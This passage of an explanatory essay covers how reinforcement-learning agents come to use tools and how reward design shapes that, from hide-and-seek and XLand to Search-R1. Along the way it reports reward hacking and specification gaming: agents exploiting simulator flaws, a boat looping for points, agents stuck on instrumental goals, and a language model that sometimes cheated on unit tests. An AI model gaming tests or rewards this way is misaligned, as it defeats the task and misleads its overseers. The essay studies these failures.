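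The researchers expected ramp defence to be the last strategy, since the hiders had apparently locked away the only tool that could get a seeker over a wall. About 270 million episodes later, seekers began to bring a box to the locked ramp, climb the ramp, and step onto the box. The simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't standing on the ground, so a seeker can grab the box beneath it and ride it to the fort. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

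Box surfing is the experiment's strongest evidence for leaving the means open. A designer listing achievements for hide-and-seek might well have included "move a ramp to a fort", but could not have included box surfing, because nobody knew it was possible. Baker and colleagues also count it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the simulation, along with hiders fleeing the play area behind a shield of boxes. The seekers earned the same reward for box surfing as for a legitimate technique.

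The researchers found the strategies by watching the agents and by recording how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked. The reward would have been a poor guide to these strategies, since hiders' scores kept falling even after they learned to defend against box surfing. The scores probably fell because a team of one or two often had no time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. However, measurements of box movement don't show which way the boxes went or why.

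The pattern also held outside the main experiment's three training runs, when the researchers changed the game. In a simpler layout, with a single room and ramps that agents could not lock, the first four strategies appeared in the same order. Hiders dealt with the ramp by dragging it into the room before blocking the doors. Tool use also emerged in variants that included food, although less varied layouts tended to produce fewer strategies.

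### What it took

In the researchers' tests of scale, the standard agent, a network with 1.6 million parameters, needed 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence. Those episodes contained 31.7 billion simulation steps and took 34 hours to run on a large distributed system. Box surfing took 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion steps.

In these experiments, the agents learned ramp defence only when trained with large batches. Each policy update used a batch of 64,000 fragments of play, each ten steps long. With half as many, the agents still reached ramp defence after a similar number of episodes, though training took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached it. Baker and colleagues write that these runs never converged, but OpenAI says only that they did not reach ramp defence within the episodes allowed, so they may just have been very slow. A plausible reason for the difference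 is that useful accidents with a ramp are rare at first. A small batch will often contain none, and random variation can obscure the few that do occur.

The agents also needed help during training from a second network, which estimates the expected return that PPO compares with each result. Baker and colleagues gave this network information about everything in the play area, including objects and agents hidden behind walls. If a seeker outside a fort can't see whether both hiders are inside, for example, the network still has their positions and can better estimate the seeker's expected return. When the researchers restricted the network to the agent's own observations, training with the same amount of computing never got past ramp use. The network is used only during training, and the agents choose their actions from their own observations.

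Other choices also made a large difference. Training became much slower when the researchers reduced the minimum number of elongated boxes or gave each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team. They didn't reward tool use, but they did a lot of design work on the objects, the rules and the training method. Some of this work is the kind of help that Sutton and Barto recommend, because it improves the value estimates without changing the goal. Still, someone who only switches from intermediate rewards to an outcome reward should not expect tool use to appear on its own.

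### Competition compared with rewards for novelty

Curiosity bonuses are another way to get an agent to explore without naming the tool. Baker and colleagues tested a simple version in the same world, with no hide-and-seek reward. The program counted how often the agent had visited each state, and rewarded it by

0.1 / √N(S)

where N(S) is the number of visits to state S. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent does best by reaching states it has rarely been in. To give the agents more to gain from exploring, the researchers started everything in one quarter of the play area.

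The results depended on what counted as a state. When the program recorded only the boxes' positions, the agent learned to navigate and moved the boxes a lot, since moving a box was the only way to reach a new state. When the program also recorded the boxes' rotation and speed, the agent moved them less. It moved them much less still when the program recorded everything a hide-and-seek agent observes.

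The number of possible states may explain why. The program divided each measurement into 30 ranges, so the two measurements for a box's position on the floor give 900 combinations. Adding one measurement for rotation and two for velocity gives 30⁵, or about 24 million. The program compressed these combinations before counting, but an agent with so many states to visit can still keep finding new ones by nudging a box, and has little reason to carry it anywhere. Random network distillation, a more sophisticated method, trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network and rewards the agent wherever the prediction is poor. It did slightly better than counting when the agent observed everything.

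Baker and colleagues conclude that rewarding novelty in a complex world requires designers to choose by hand which features count as new, while competition doesn't. OpenAI adds that the novelty-seeking agents moved objects with no apparent direction, whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. This is fair evidence that competition works better than novelty as the only source of reward, but it doesn't settle what novelty can add to an outcome reward, as in the trap-tube experiment.

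Baker and colleagues also did not train any hide-and-seek agents with a reward for moving ramps or building forts, so the experiment lacks the comparison that matters most to someone choosing between the two approaches. Their result shows that agents can learn to use tools without such rewards, but not how much faster they would have learned with them.

### Testing the skills on other tasks

If agents had learned to handle boxes in general, and not just to win at hide-and-seek, the practice should help them with other tasks. To test this, the researchers designed five tasks and compared three groups of agents: those that had first played hide-and-seek, those that had first been trained to seek novelty, and those that started from scratch.

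| Task | What the agent must do | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went left or right behind a wall | Slightly worse than novelty agents |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it must discover, using ramps to change rooms | Slightly better than both |
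| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as starting from scratch, but slightly slower |

Three wins out of five is a weak result, and the loss on shelter construction is the most revealing because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of episodes building shelters. They still took slightly longer to learn to build one around a cylinder than agents that had never touched a box. The researchers also tested policies saved at each of the six stages. In the two construction tasks, a policy from the running-and-chasing stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. So even the gain on the blueprint task may have little to do with learning to use tools. Results improved steadily from stage to stage only on the tasks that involved navigation and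 memory. On lock and return, the last stage's policy did 20% better than the first's.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the skills were "entangled" with hide-and-seek, meaning the agents could reuse outside the game some of what they had learned to perceive, but could not easily reuse what they had learned to do. Within the game, the agents coped well with small changes. When the researchers added a third and fourth ramp, or up to six hiders, the hiders' scores fell only gradually.

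In these tests, the researchers wanted agents to carry out particular tasks whose steps they could list, and they rewarded the steps. In lock and return, the agent earned 5 for locking the box, and a smaller reward each time it moved closer to the box or, later, to its own starting point. In sequential lock, it also earned 5 for each correct box.

### Tool use without an opponent

Many tasks have no opponent, so it matters whether tool use can emerge without one. In *Emergence of Different Modes of Tool Use in a Reaching and Dragging Task*, Nguyen and Choe (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to drag an object to the bottom of an arena. The object starts out of reach, so the arm has to pick up a T-, L- or I-shaped tool and drag the object with it. The reward shaping, which Nguyen and Choe describe as minimal, covers every stage of handling the tool.

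| Situation | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Gripper away from the tool | Up to 0.125, more when closer |
| Gripper at the tool | 0.125 |
| Gripper holding the tool | 0.25 to 1.5, more when the tool's tip is closer to the object |
| Gripper holding the tool, with its tip at the object | 1.5 to 3 |
| Object at the bottom | 300, plus 3 for every step left out of 500, and the episode ends |

These are intermediate rewards, so the agent's tool use was not emergent in the sense that it was in hide-and-seek. The rewards could even have encouraged the agent never to finish, because holding the tool against the object for most of an episode could earn well over 1,000 points, while the trained agent averaged 943 per episode with the T-shaped tool. The discount factor of 0.99 removes this incentive. Earning 3 points at every step forever has a discounted value of 3 / (1 − 0.99), or 300, and delivering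 the object earns at least 300 immediately.

The reward did leave open how the arm should use the tool once it had it, and the agent found methods its designers had not asked for. The I-shaped tool has no hook, so the object tends to slip off it. In 71% of the cases Nguyen and Choe analysed, the agent reached well past the object and made a wide sweep. In 11%, it used the tool as a bat to hit the object. It also sometimes threw the tool at the object, which worked because the final reward depends only on where the object ends up. When the L-shaped tool's hook pointed the wrong way, the agent either used the tool as a straight stick or moved it round to the far side of the object and hooked the object from there.

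Training took only 19,000 episodes, about a week on a desktop computer, and all five runs converged. But the final agent succeeded in only 62% of episodes with the T-shaped tool and 45% with the I-shaped one. The task is much simpler than hide-and-seek, so the number of episodes can't be compared directly with the 132 million used there. Still, the study suggests a compromise, in which designers reward an agent for picking up the tool and let it work out the technique. The trap-tube experiment is better evidence that a lone agent can learn to use a tool with no reward for the tool at all, though those agents needed a curiosity bonus.

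### Training on many games at once

Baker and colleagues accepted that their game would probably not produce more than six strategies. They hoped that agents in more varied worlds would learn skills they could use elsewhere. Two years later, Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscapes and the games.

Each game gives a player a goal made up of simple relations, such as being near an object, seeing another player or holding something. A goal can have several options, each with several conditions, and the reward at every step is

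r = max over options ( min over that option's conditions φ )

where φ is 1 if a condition is true and 0 if it is false. The minimum is 1 only when every condition in an option is true, and the maximum is 1 when at least one option is complete. So the player earns 1 for each step in which its goal is satisfied, and nothing for making progress towards it. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's goal is to see its opponent, and the hider's is for the opponent not to see it.

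In XLand, how a player can satisfy its goal depends on the landscape. If the goal is to hold a sphere and the sphere is nearby, the player can pick it up. If the sphere is on a higher floor, the player may have to manipulate another object to get to it. None of the relations that make up the goals describes using one object to reach another, so a player that does this has found the method itself. But some XLand goals reward holding an object, which hide-and-seek did not, so agents in XLand had a direct incentive to learn part of the skill.

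Ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of games did not produce generally capable agents, so Stooke and colleagues kept changing the games to suit what the agents could currently do. They also trained several generations of agents, each learning from the one before. The final agent earned some reward in every test level that people could solve. The tests included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had not trained on. The researchers list "simple tool use" and experimenting by trial and error among the behaviours that emerged.

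The XLand results on learning new tasks are more encouraging than those from hide-and-seek. Another 100 million steps of training on a new game, about 30 minutes on the XLand system, could greatly improve the agent's performance, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. This is consistent with the idea that training on varied games makes skills easier to reuse. However, the two teams used different tests, and XLand differed from hide-and-seek in its training method as well as its range of games, so variety alone may not explain the improvement.

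Adding variety makes it harder for people to keep track of what agents have learned. Baker and colleagues expected that watching the agents play would become impractical as worlds grew. As its title indicates, the more recent *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) uses language models that can also process images to inspect the agents' policies.

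### Is the experience worth its cost?

Critics can fairly object that emergence is wasteful. Seekers took about 100 million episodes to learn to use a ramp, a skill a designer could have described in one sentence. Baker and colleagues agree that their agents need an enormous amount of experience, and think this is likely because the reward does not directly target the resulting behaviour.

Supporters of emergent tool use reply that the alternative takes a lot of people's time, because someone has to write each reward function or record each demonstration. An agent trained this way also has little left to learn once it has done what the reward function or demonstration describes. Supporters doubt that this approach will scale to more complex tasks. Better algorithms could also let tool use emerge from less experience.

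Rewarding intermediate steps may also save less training than it seems to. At 20 timesteps a second, VPT's 1.3 million episodes with item rewards come to nearly 16 billion timesteps. That is about half of what hide-and-seek agents needed to reach ramp defence, and the VPT agent had already been trained by imitation. The two worlds are too different for an exact comparison, but VPT's long task still took a lot of training even with rewards for intermediate steps.

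The reply is convincing for tasks whose steps nobody can list in advance, as with box surfing. It is much weaker when people already know the steps, and it assumes a fast and accurate simulator, since no physical robot could play 100 million games. An autocurriculum also requires competition, as in hide-and-seek, where ramps became useful because the hiders had learned to build forts. An agent looking for diamonds in Minecraft has no opponent whose progress makes a pickaxe more useful, so its first pickaxe is as hard to discover after a million episodes as at the start.

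## Whether rewarding a tool makes it a goal

An agent pursues a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* only as a means to something else. In the ramp task, the designers want the agent to reach the target, and they care about the ramp only because it helps. But if they give a reward of 0.2 for grabbing the ramp and 1 for reaching the target, both rewards are added to the same total, and nothing in the reward marks grabbing the ramp as only a means.

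Rewarding tool use can go wrong in two ways. The extra reward may mean that an agent scores highest by playing with the ramp instead of crossing the wall. In a simple task, designers can check for this with arithmetic before training. Training may also leave the agent with a lasting tendency to fetch ramps, which becomes visible only when someone opens a door in the wall and the ramp is no longer useful. Arithmetic on the reward can't rule out this tendency, because it depends on what the agent has learned as well as on the reward.

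### Payments that an agent can collect repeatedly

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it gained reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back. Some later papers describe the bicycle as circling the goal, but the original account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, places the circles around the starting point.

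Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back still loses only 1. The agent can therefore gain 1 point every two moves by going back and forth. Without discounting, 200 of these moves earn the same 100 points as reaching the goal, and the agent can keep going after that.

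Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a similar case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Their agent steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but the agent earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the track, so it learned to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over. As DeepMind (2020) points out, the reward for the blocks had changed the best policy, so a better learning algorithm would only have made the boat circle more efficiently.

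Both cases resemble that of the ramp agent, which grabs and releases the ramp until time runs out, although neither involves a tool. In each, the agent can keep its reward and return to the state it was in before earning it.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

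F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount rate. The agent gains points when it moves to a state with a higher potential, and it loses them when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards for an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as do γ²Φ(s₂) and the later terms. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and it depends on where the agent started, not on its actions. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, since a policy that was 1 point short of the best is still 1 point short.

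When an episode ends, no later step cancels the last potential, so designers have to set the potential of every final state to zero, including states where the agent has run out of time. Otherwise an agent could finish the episode holding the tool and keep the reward for holding it.

Suppose γ is 0.9. The agent can pick up a tool on its first step and then reach a goal worth 5 points three steps later. Or it can keep putting the tool down and picking it up again, which takes two steps each time. The table compares a reward of 1 point per pick-up with potential-based shaping, where Φ is 1 while the agent holds the tool and 0 otherwise.

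| What the agent does | Return with 1 point per pick-up | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up the tool and puts it down, forever | 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26 | 0 |
| Picks up the tool once and reaches the goal | 1 + 0.729 × 5 = 4.65 | 0.729 × 5 = 3.65 |

If the agent gets a reward for each pick-up, it does better to pick up the tool and put it down forever than to reach the goal. With potential-based shaping, only reaching the goal yields a net reward. Picking up the tool gives a reward of 0.9, and putting it down gives a penalty of 1. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the reward exactly. Holding the tool forever gains nothing either, because the penalty of 0.1 per step also adds up to 0.9 after discounting.

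In this example, making the goal worth 6 points would be enough to fix the first scheme. But the loop is worth more as the discount rate gets closer to 1, and long tasks need a rate close to 1. At DreamerV3's rate of 0.997, the loop would be worth about 167 points, so the goal would have to be worth slightly more than that.

Rewards that cancel out can still speed up learning, because the agent receives 0.9 as soon as it picks up the tool and loses it only later. Klassen notes that learning would be easiest if each state's potential equalled its true value, because the agent could then choose well by looking only one step ahead. A potential is in effect the designer's guess at how valuable each state is, and it works much like the initial value estimates that Sutton and Barto recommend.

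A list of milestones can be turned into a potential. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, at a cost of 1 point per step. One of their potentials was

Φ = −t × (4.5 − n) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45, and each flag raises it by 10. Reaching the goal raises it by the last 5. There is no discounting in this task, so the agent always gains 45 points in total, whichever route it takes. The cost per step still makes the shortest route the best.

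Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward of a different form can change the best policy in some environment. Such a reward may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know enough about the task to check. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later described the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, and an agent may stop improving long before it reaches that policy. Suppose the designers give a high potential to holding the ramp but overlook an open door. The best policy still uses the door. But early in training, the shaping rewards the agent for going to the ramp, and it may settle into that route without trying the door often enough to learn that the door is quicker.

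### Payments that an agent can collect only once

Once-only rewards, like those for achievements in Crafter, also prevent loops. But the agent keeps the reward even if the tool is useless, so getting that tool can still be worth a detour.

In the earlier open-door example, let γ be 0.9 and the target be worth 5 points. If the agent walks through the door and arrives on step 4, its return is 0.9³ × 5, or 3.65. If it first picks up the ramp on step 2, for a once-only reward of 1, it arrives on step 6 and its return is 0.9 + 0.9⁵ × 5, or 3.85. The best policy is now to fetch a ramp that serves no purpose. With potential-based shaping, the detour would be worth 2.95, so the agent would use the door.

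In this example, a reward below about 0.77 would have avoided the problem, because the door would have remained the better choice. Once-only rewards are therefore safe when they are worth less to the agent than what it loses through the delay they cause, but designers can be sure of this only if they roughly know the alternatives. The same conflict can arise between two items on a list, as when the VPT agent could reach its next reward fastest by digging for stone and leaving its crafting table behind.

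### How small a payment can outweigh the goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, built a minimal three-state example of a harsher situation, in which the agent can collect a reward for the means at every step.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move on, which succeeds with probability ε |
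| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Return to the common state |

The agent plays forever, and its designers want the highest average reward per step. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. The agent then waits an average of 15 steps in the common state, spends one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and starts again. A round takes 17 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 1.12 per step. The agent does worst if it stays at the instrumental goal, where it averages −1 per step.

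Now suppose the designers replace the −1 with a reward of p to encourage the agent to reach the instrumental goal. Staying there earns p at every step, while a full round earns 20 + p over 17 steps. Staying is better when 17p is greater than 20 + p, which is when p is greater than 1.25. A reward just over one-sixteenth the size of the goal's is enough to make the agent stop just short of the goal and never move again. The agent then does very well on the modified reward but gets −1 per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

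The less often the agent can reach the terminal goal, the smaller the reward that has this effect. If the average wait were 99 steps instead of 15, a reward of just over 0.2 would be enough.

Marklund and colleagues give a general definition of this kind of mistake, which they call *conflation* of reward and value. Let r be the true reward and V* the value of each state, meaning how much more than the long-run average an agent can expect to earn in total if it starts there and plays as well as possible. A flawed reward r̂ conflates the two if

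c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. Multiplying every reward by c or adding k to all of them doesn't change which policy is best, so β is the number that matters. It measures how far the flawed reward pays for being in promising places and not for achieving anything there.

In the example, the instrumental goal is about 16.8 points more valuable than the common state, because an agent that starts there skips a wait of 15 steps, each worth 1.12 on average. With β at 0.10, the instrumental goal has a flawed reward of about 0.78, and the agent still goes on to the terminal goal. With β at 0.15, the flawed reward is about 1.66, and the agent stays at the instrumental goal. The change comes at a β of about 0.13, so a reward function made up of 87% correct reward and 13% value produces the worst behaviour the environment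 allows.

Their main theorem is that this can happen at any degree of conflation β, however small. Their proof shows that in the example, the best policy under the flawed reward has a true average of −1 if M exceeds 9/β² and ε is below β/3. With β at 1%, that means a goal worth more than 90,000 points and an average wait of more than 300 steps. Milder conditions may also be enough, but slight conflation is not disastrous in every case.

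Klassen recommends using these same values, V*, as a potential, and the two results are consistent. If designers reward the agent with V* at every step, it stays wherever V* is high. If they reward changes in V* instead, the agent gains from reaching the instrumental goal but not from staying there. In practice, however, nobody knows V* exactly. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and others on a closely related reward, the *advantage*, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. This reward also preserves the best policy, but agents did poorly when the researchers used learned approximations of it.

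### Where this kind of reward comes from

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble in environments where the agent can't often visit some high-reward states but can often visit other states that have a high value and earn much less reward than average. Minecraft is such an environment, because a diamond takes a long time to find, while an agent that has made an iron pickaxe can keep holding it indefinitely. An agent rewarded for every step it held the pickaxe could do best by standing still. The diamond projects avoided this by rewarding an agent for obtaining a pickaxe, and only once per episode.

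Designers might not make such an obvious mistake themselves, but Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards that a program learns from people's judgements. In one common method, people watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one, and the program looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. The program assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but they are likely to prefer a clip that ends with the agent in a promising position.

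Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single moves from the same starting state, judge them by what they will lead to, and provide unlimited data, the learned reward is V* plus a constant. In this extreme case, conflation is complete (β = 1). In the three-state example with ε at 1/15, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is more than about 1.08, which covers almost every case in which the terminal goal was worth reaching. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, so they reduce the conflation but don't remove it.

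The best evidence that this happens outside a toy example comes from Atari games, on which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ended the game. Instead, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. It could reach the goal only once, but it earned learned reward for as long as it stood on the top rung. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues treat as a different flaw in the learned reward.

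They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute or so, then gradually builds up to longer periods. A reward learned from professional therapists' sessions might give credit for each short success. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist and so generates no more reward, which means the policy with the highest return might repeat the one-minute exercise forever. A company would presumably notice this and fix it, but the next version could get stuck on another step of the treatment.

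Marklund and colleagues' theorem on slight conflation applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general one to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. The example depends on the agent being able to collect the reward for the instrumental goal without limit. If the designers gave that reward only when the agent arrived at the goal, staying there would earn −1 per step and the problem would disappear.

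### A goal that nobody rewarded

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding only the final result isn't enough to keep a tool from becoming a goal. They trained an agent with PPO in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it came across, and opening a chest used up one key. It earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for the keys. A key in this game is a tool in the same sense as a pickaxe in Crafter.

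The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Langosco and colleagues then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. The detours delayed the remaining rewards. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, instead of opening chests.

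The training mazes explain how this could happen. In a maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, the agent can open only as many chests as it has keys. An agent that tries to collect every key and opens chests along the way does almost exactly as well as one that tries to open as many chests as possible, so training does little to favour either strategy. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, an agent that tries to collect every key goes after more keys than it needs to open the chests.

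This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. Unlike the agent in the boat race, which scored highly on the reward it was given, the agent in the maze scored worse than it could have, even though its reward was correct.

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment has to be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some substitute goal has to correlate with the reward in training but not later. They expect agents to favour substitutes that are simpler or more common than the real goal. Tools are good candidates on both counts, even when only the outcome is rewarded. An agent reaches a key before it reaches a chest, and in the training mazes every extra key could open another chest.

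More varied training can help. In another of their games, CoinRun, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, however, an agent that had learned to look for cheese in the top right corner kept relying on that location until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region. For the key collector, the obvious addition to training would be mazes with spare keys, but somebody would have to think of them in advance.

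It is also unclear how literally to take the word "goal". Langosco and colleagues infer the agent's goal from its behaviour, and they accept that other goals might explain the same behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent's policy and the network that estimates the value of states had learned different substitutes for the coin. The value network gave the highest values to states next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. A policy that aimed for those states would have stopped at the wall, but when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

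Langosco and colleagues did not train a second agent with a reward for each key, which would have shown whether the reward strengthens the tendency. It might have made little difference in the training mazes, where collecting every key was already useful. It should matter more if training continued in mazes with more keys than the agent needs. An agent rewarded only for chests would lose a little reward on every detour and could gradually unlearn the habit. An agent that earned 0.2 per key would still gain reward from the spare ones, so it might keep collecting them. If this is right, a tool can become a goal without being rewarded, but rewarding it can prevent later training from correcting the mistake.

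### Whether agents pursue reward at all

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained agent usually won't try to get as much reward as it can, though much of the reasoning about added rewards assumes it will. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and he doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default.

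In algorithms such as PPO, he argues, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is processing the trash, the bin and the movement of its arm, so the update strengthens the computations that connect them. Even if the robot later learns that the button triggers these updates, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never strengthened any computation aimed at the button. It might even have a reason not to, since a robot that came to care about the button would put away less trash.

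Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If the target in a task is the only red object, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. He compares this with evolution, which selected animals for genetic fitness without making them pursue fitness as such.

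On Turner's account, rewarding an agent for grabbing a ramp doesn't necessarily make reward the agent's goal. It strengthens whatever led to the grab, which may be a tendency to approach ramps. An outcome reward for opening chests can likewise strengthen a tendency to collect keys, because the computations that lead to opening a chest include those that collect keys. The account therefore fits the keys-and-chests result well, though it did not predict which habit would dominate.

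This argument also gives designers less reason to trust potential-based shaping. Turner points out that theorems about agents reaching the best policy depend on conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action often enough. In the earlier example, the reward of 0.9 immediately strengthens picking up the tool, and later penalties have to weaken it again if the tool turns out to be useless. If the agent rarely experiences those penalties in the right situations, the habit could survive even though the best policy doesn't include it.

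Other researchers think Turner goes too far. Turner reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, disagreed with him after a talk on the subject. In a review of Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi accepts that agents don't necessarily seek reward, but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025, which sometimes cheated on unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works. He is unsure how strategic such behaviour will become.

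Turner himself raises two points that strengthen this reply. First, if an agent trains on many different tasks, computations about what earns reward could be useful in all of them, while a habit such as grabbing trash is useful in only one. Broad training might therefore strengthen reward-seeking more than any single habit. Turner answers that broad training selects equally for agents that simply do the rewarded tasks. Second, he says he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already read about tests, scores and rewards, so it doesn't have to discover that they exist. Both points apply much more to current language models than to an agent in a maze.

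A model could cheat on tests without caring about reward. Passing tests earned reward in training, so the model may have learned to make tests pass, just as the maze agent learned to collect keys. A December 2025 post that links to Turner's essay makes this objection in its title, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to put the model in a situation where it knows that passing the tests earns no reward.

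The same test would work for tools. An agent that seeks reward should leave a tool alone if it knows that the tool brings no reward, while an agent for which the tool has become a goal should still pick it up. The keys-and-chests agent picked up the useless keys, but it had never been in a maze where keys were plentiful, so it may have expected the extra keys to open more chests.

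## Whether language models learn tool use from the final answer alone

Early language models learned to call tools by imitating examples, as *Toolformer* did, or by following instructions in the prompt. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that good examples are hard to collect in large numbers. In 2025, several teams left out the examples and rewarded models only for their final answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already made its DeepSeek-R1 model much better at reasoning by rewarding correct answers, and the teams wanted to know whether tool use would develop the same way.

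### One training step

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model reasons in writing and can run searches before it answers. Each search adds the three best-matching passages to the text. A program gives the attempt a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, whether or not the model searched.

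A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same question several times and gives each attempt a relative score:

score = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts. It searches in four of them and gets three right, then answers from memory in the other four and gets one right. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt scores +1 and each wrong one −1. The algorithm makes everything the model wrote in the right attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. The four attempts with a search have a total score of +2, and the four from memory have a total of −2. The model therefore becomes more likely to search, even though the reward depends only on the final answer.

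Rewarding only the final answer is a crude way to give credit, because a pointless query in a successful attempt gets as much credit as a useful one. Over many attempts these errors should average out, since a query that makes no difference is just as common in failures as in successes.

The algorithm has to skip the passages that came from the search engine when it updates the model, since the model didn't write them. When Jin and colleagues trained without skipping them, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%. For their main results they used PPO, which compares each attempt with a learned estimate instead of a group average but makes helpful searches more likely in much the same way.

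Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, express the effect as an equation. For a given question, let I be the share of attempts that use a tool, C the success rate of those attempts, and D the success rate of the rest. The overall success rate is A = IC + (1 − I)D. In an idealised version of training, each possible attempt becomes more common at a rate equal to its reward minus A, multiplied by how common it already is. Attempts with a tool earn C on average, so their share changes at the rate

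I(C − A) = I(1 − I)(C − D)

In the example, this rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Tool use grows when it makes success more likely, shrinks when it makes success less likely, and otherwise stays the same. It also grows slowly while it is rare. If only one attempt in a hundred included a search, the rate would be about 0.005, and if none did, it would be zero, however useful searching might be. An outcome reward can strengthen only the calls that the model already makes sometimes, which is one reason some developers add a tool bonus.

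### Learning to search

Jin and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Some were *base models*, trained only to continue text, and others had also been trained to follow instructions. None had been trained to imitate examples of searching before the reinforcement learning began.

The 7-billion-parameter base model, trained by reinforcement learning with a search engine, averaged 43.1% accuracy across seven sets of questions. When the researchers trained the same model on the same training questions without a search engine, it averaged 27.6%, so access to search added about 15 points. They also tried the standard method of searching once for the question itself and giving the results to a model, which averaged 30.4%. That model wasn't trained on the questions, so the gap of nearly 13 points doesn't come entirely from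 better searching.

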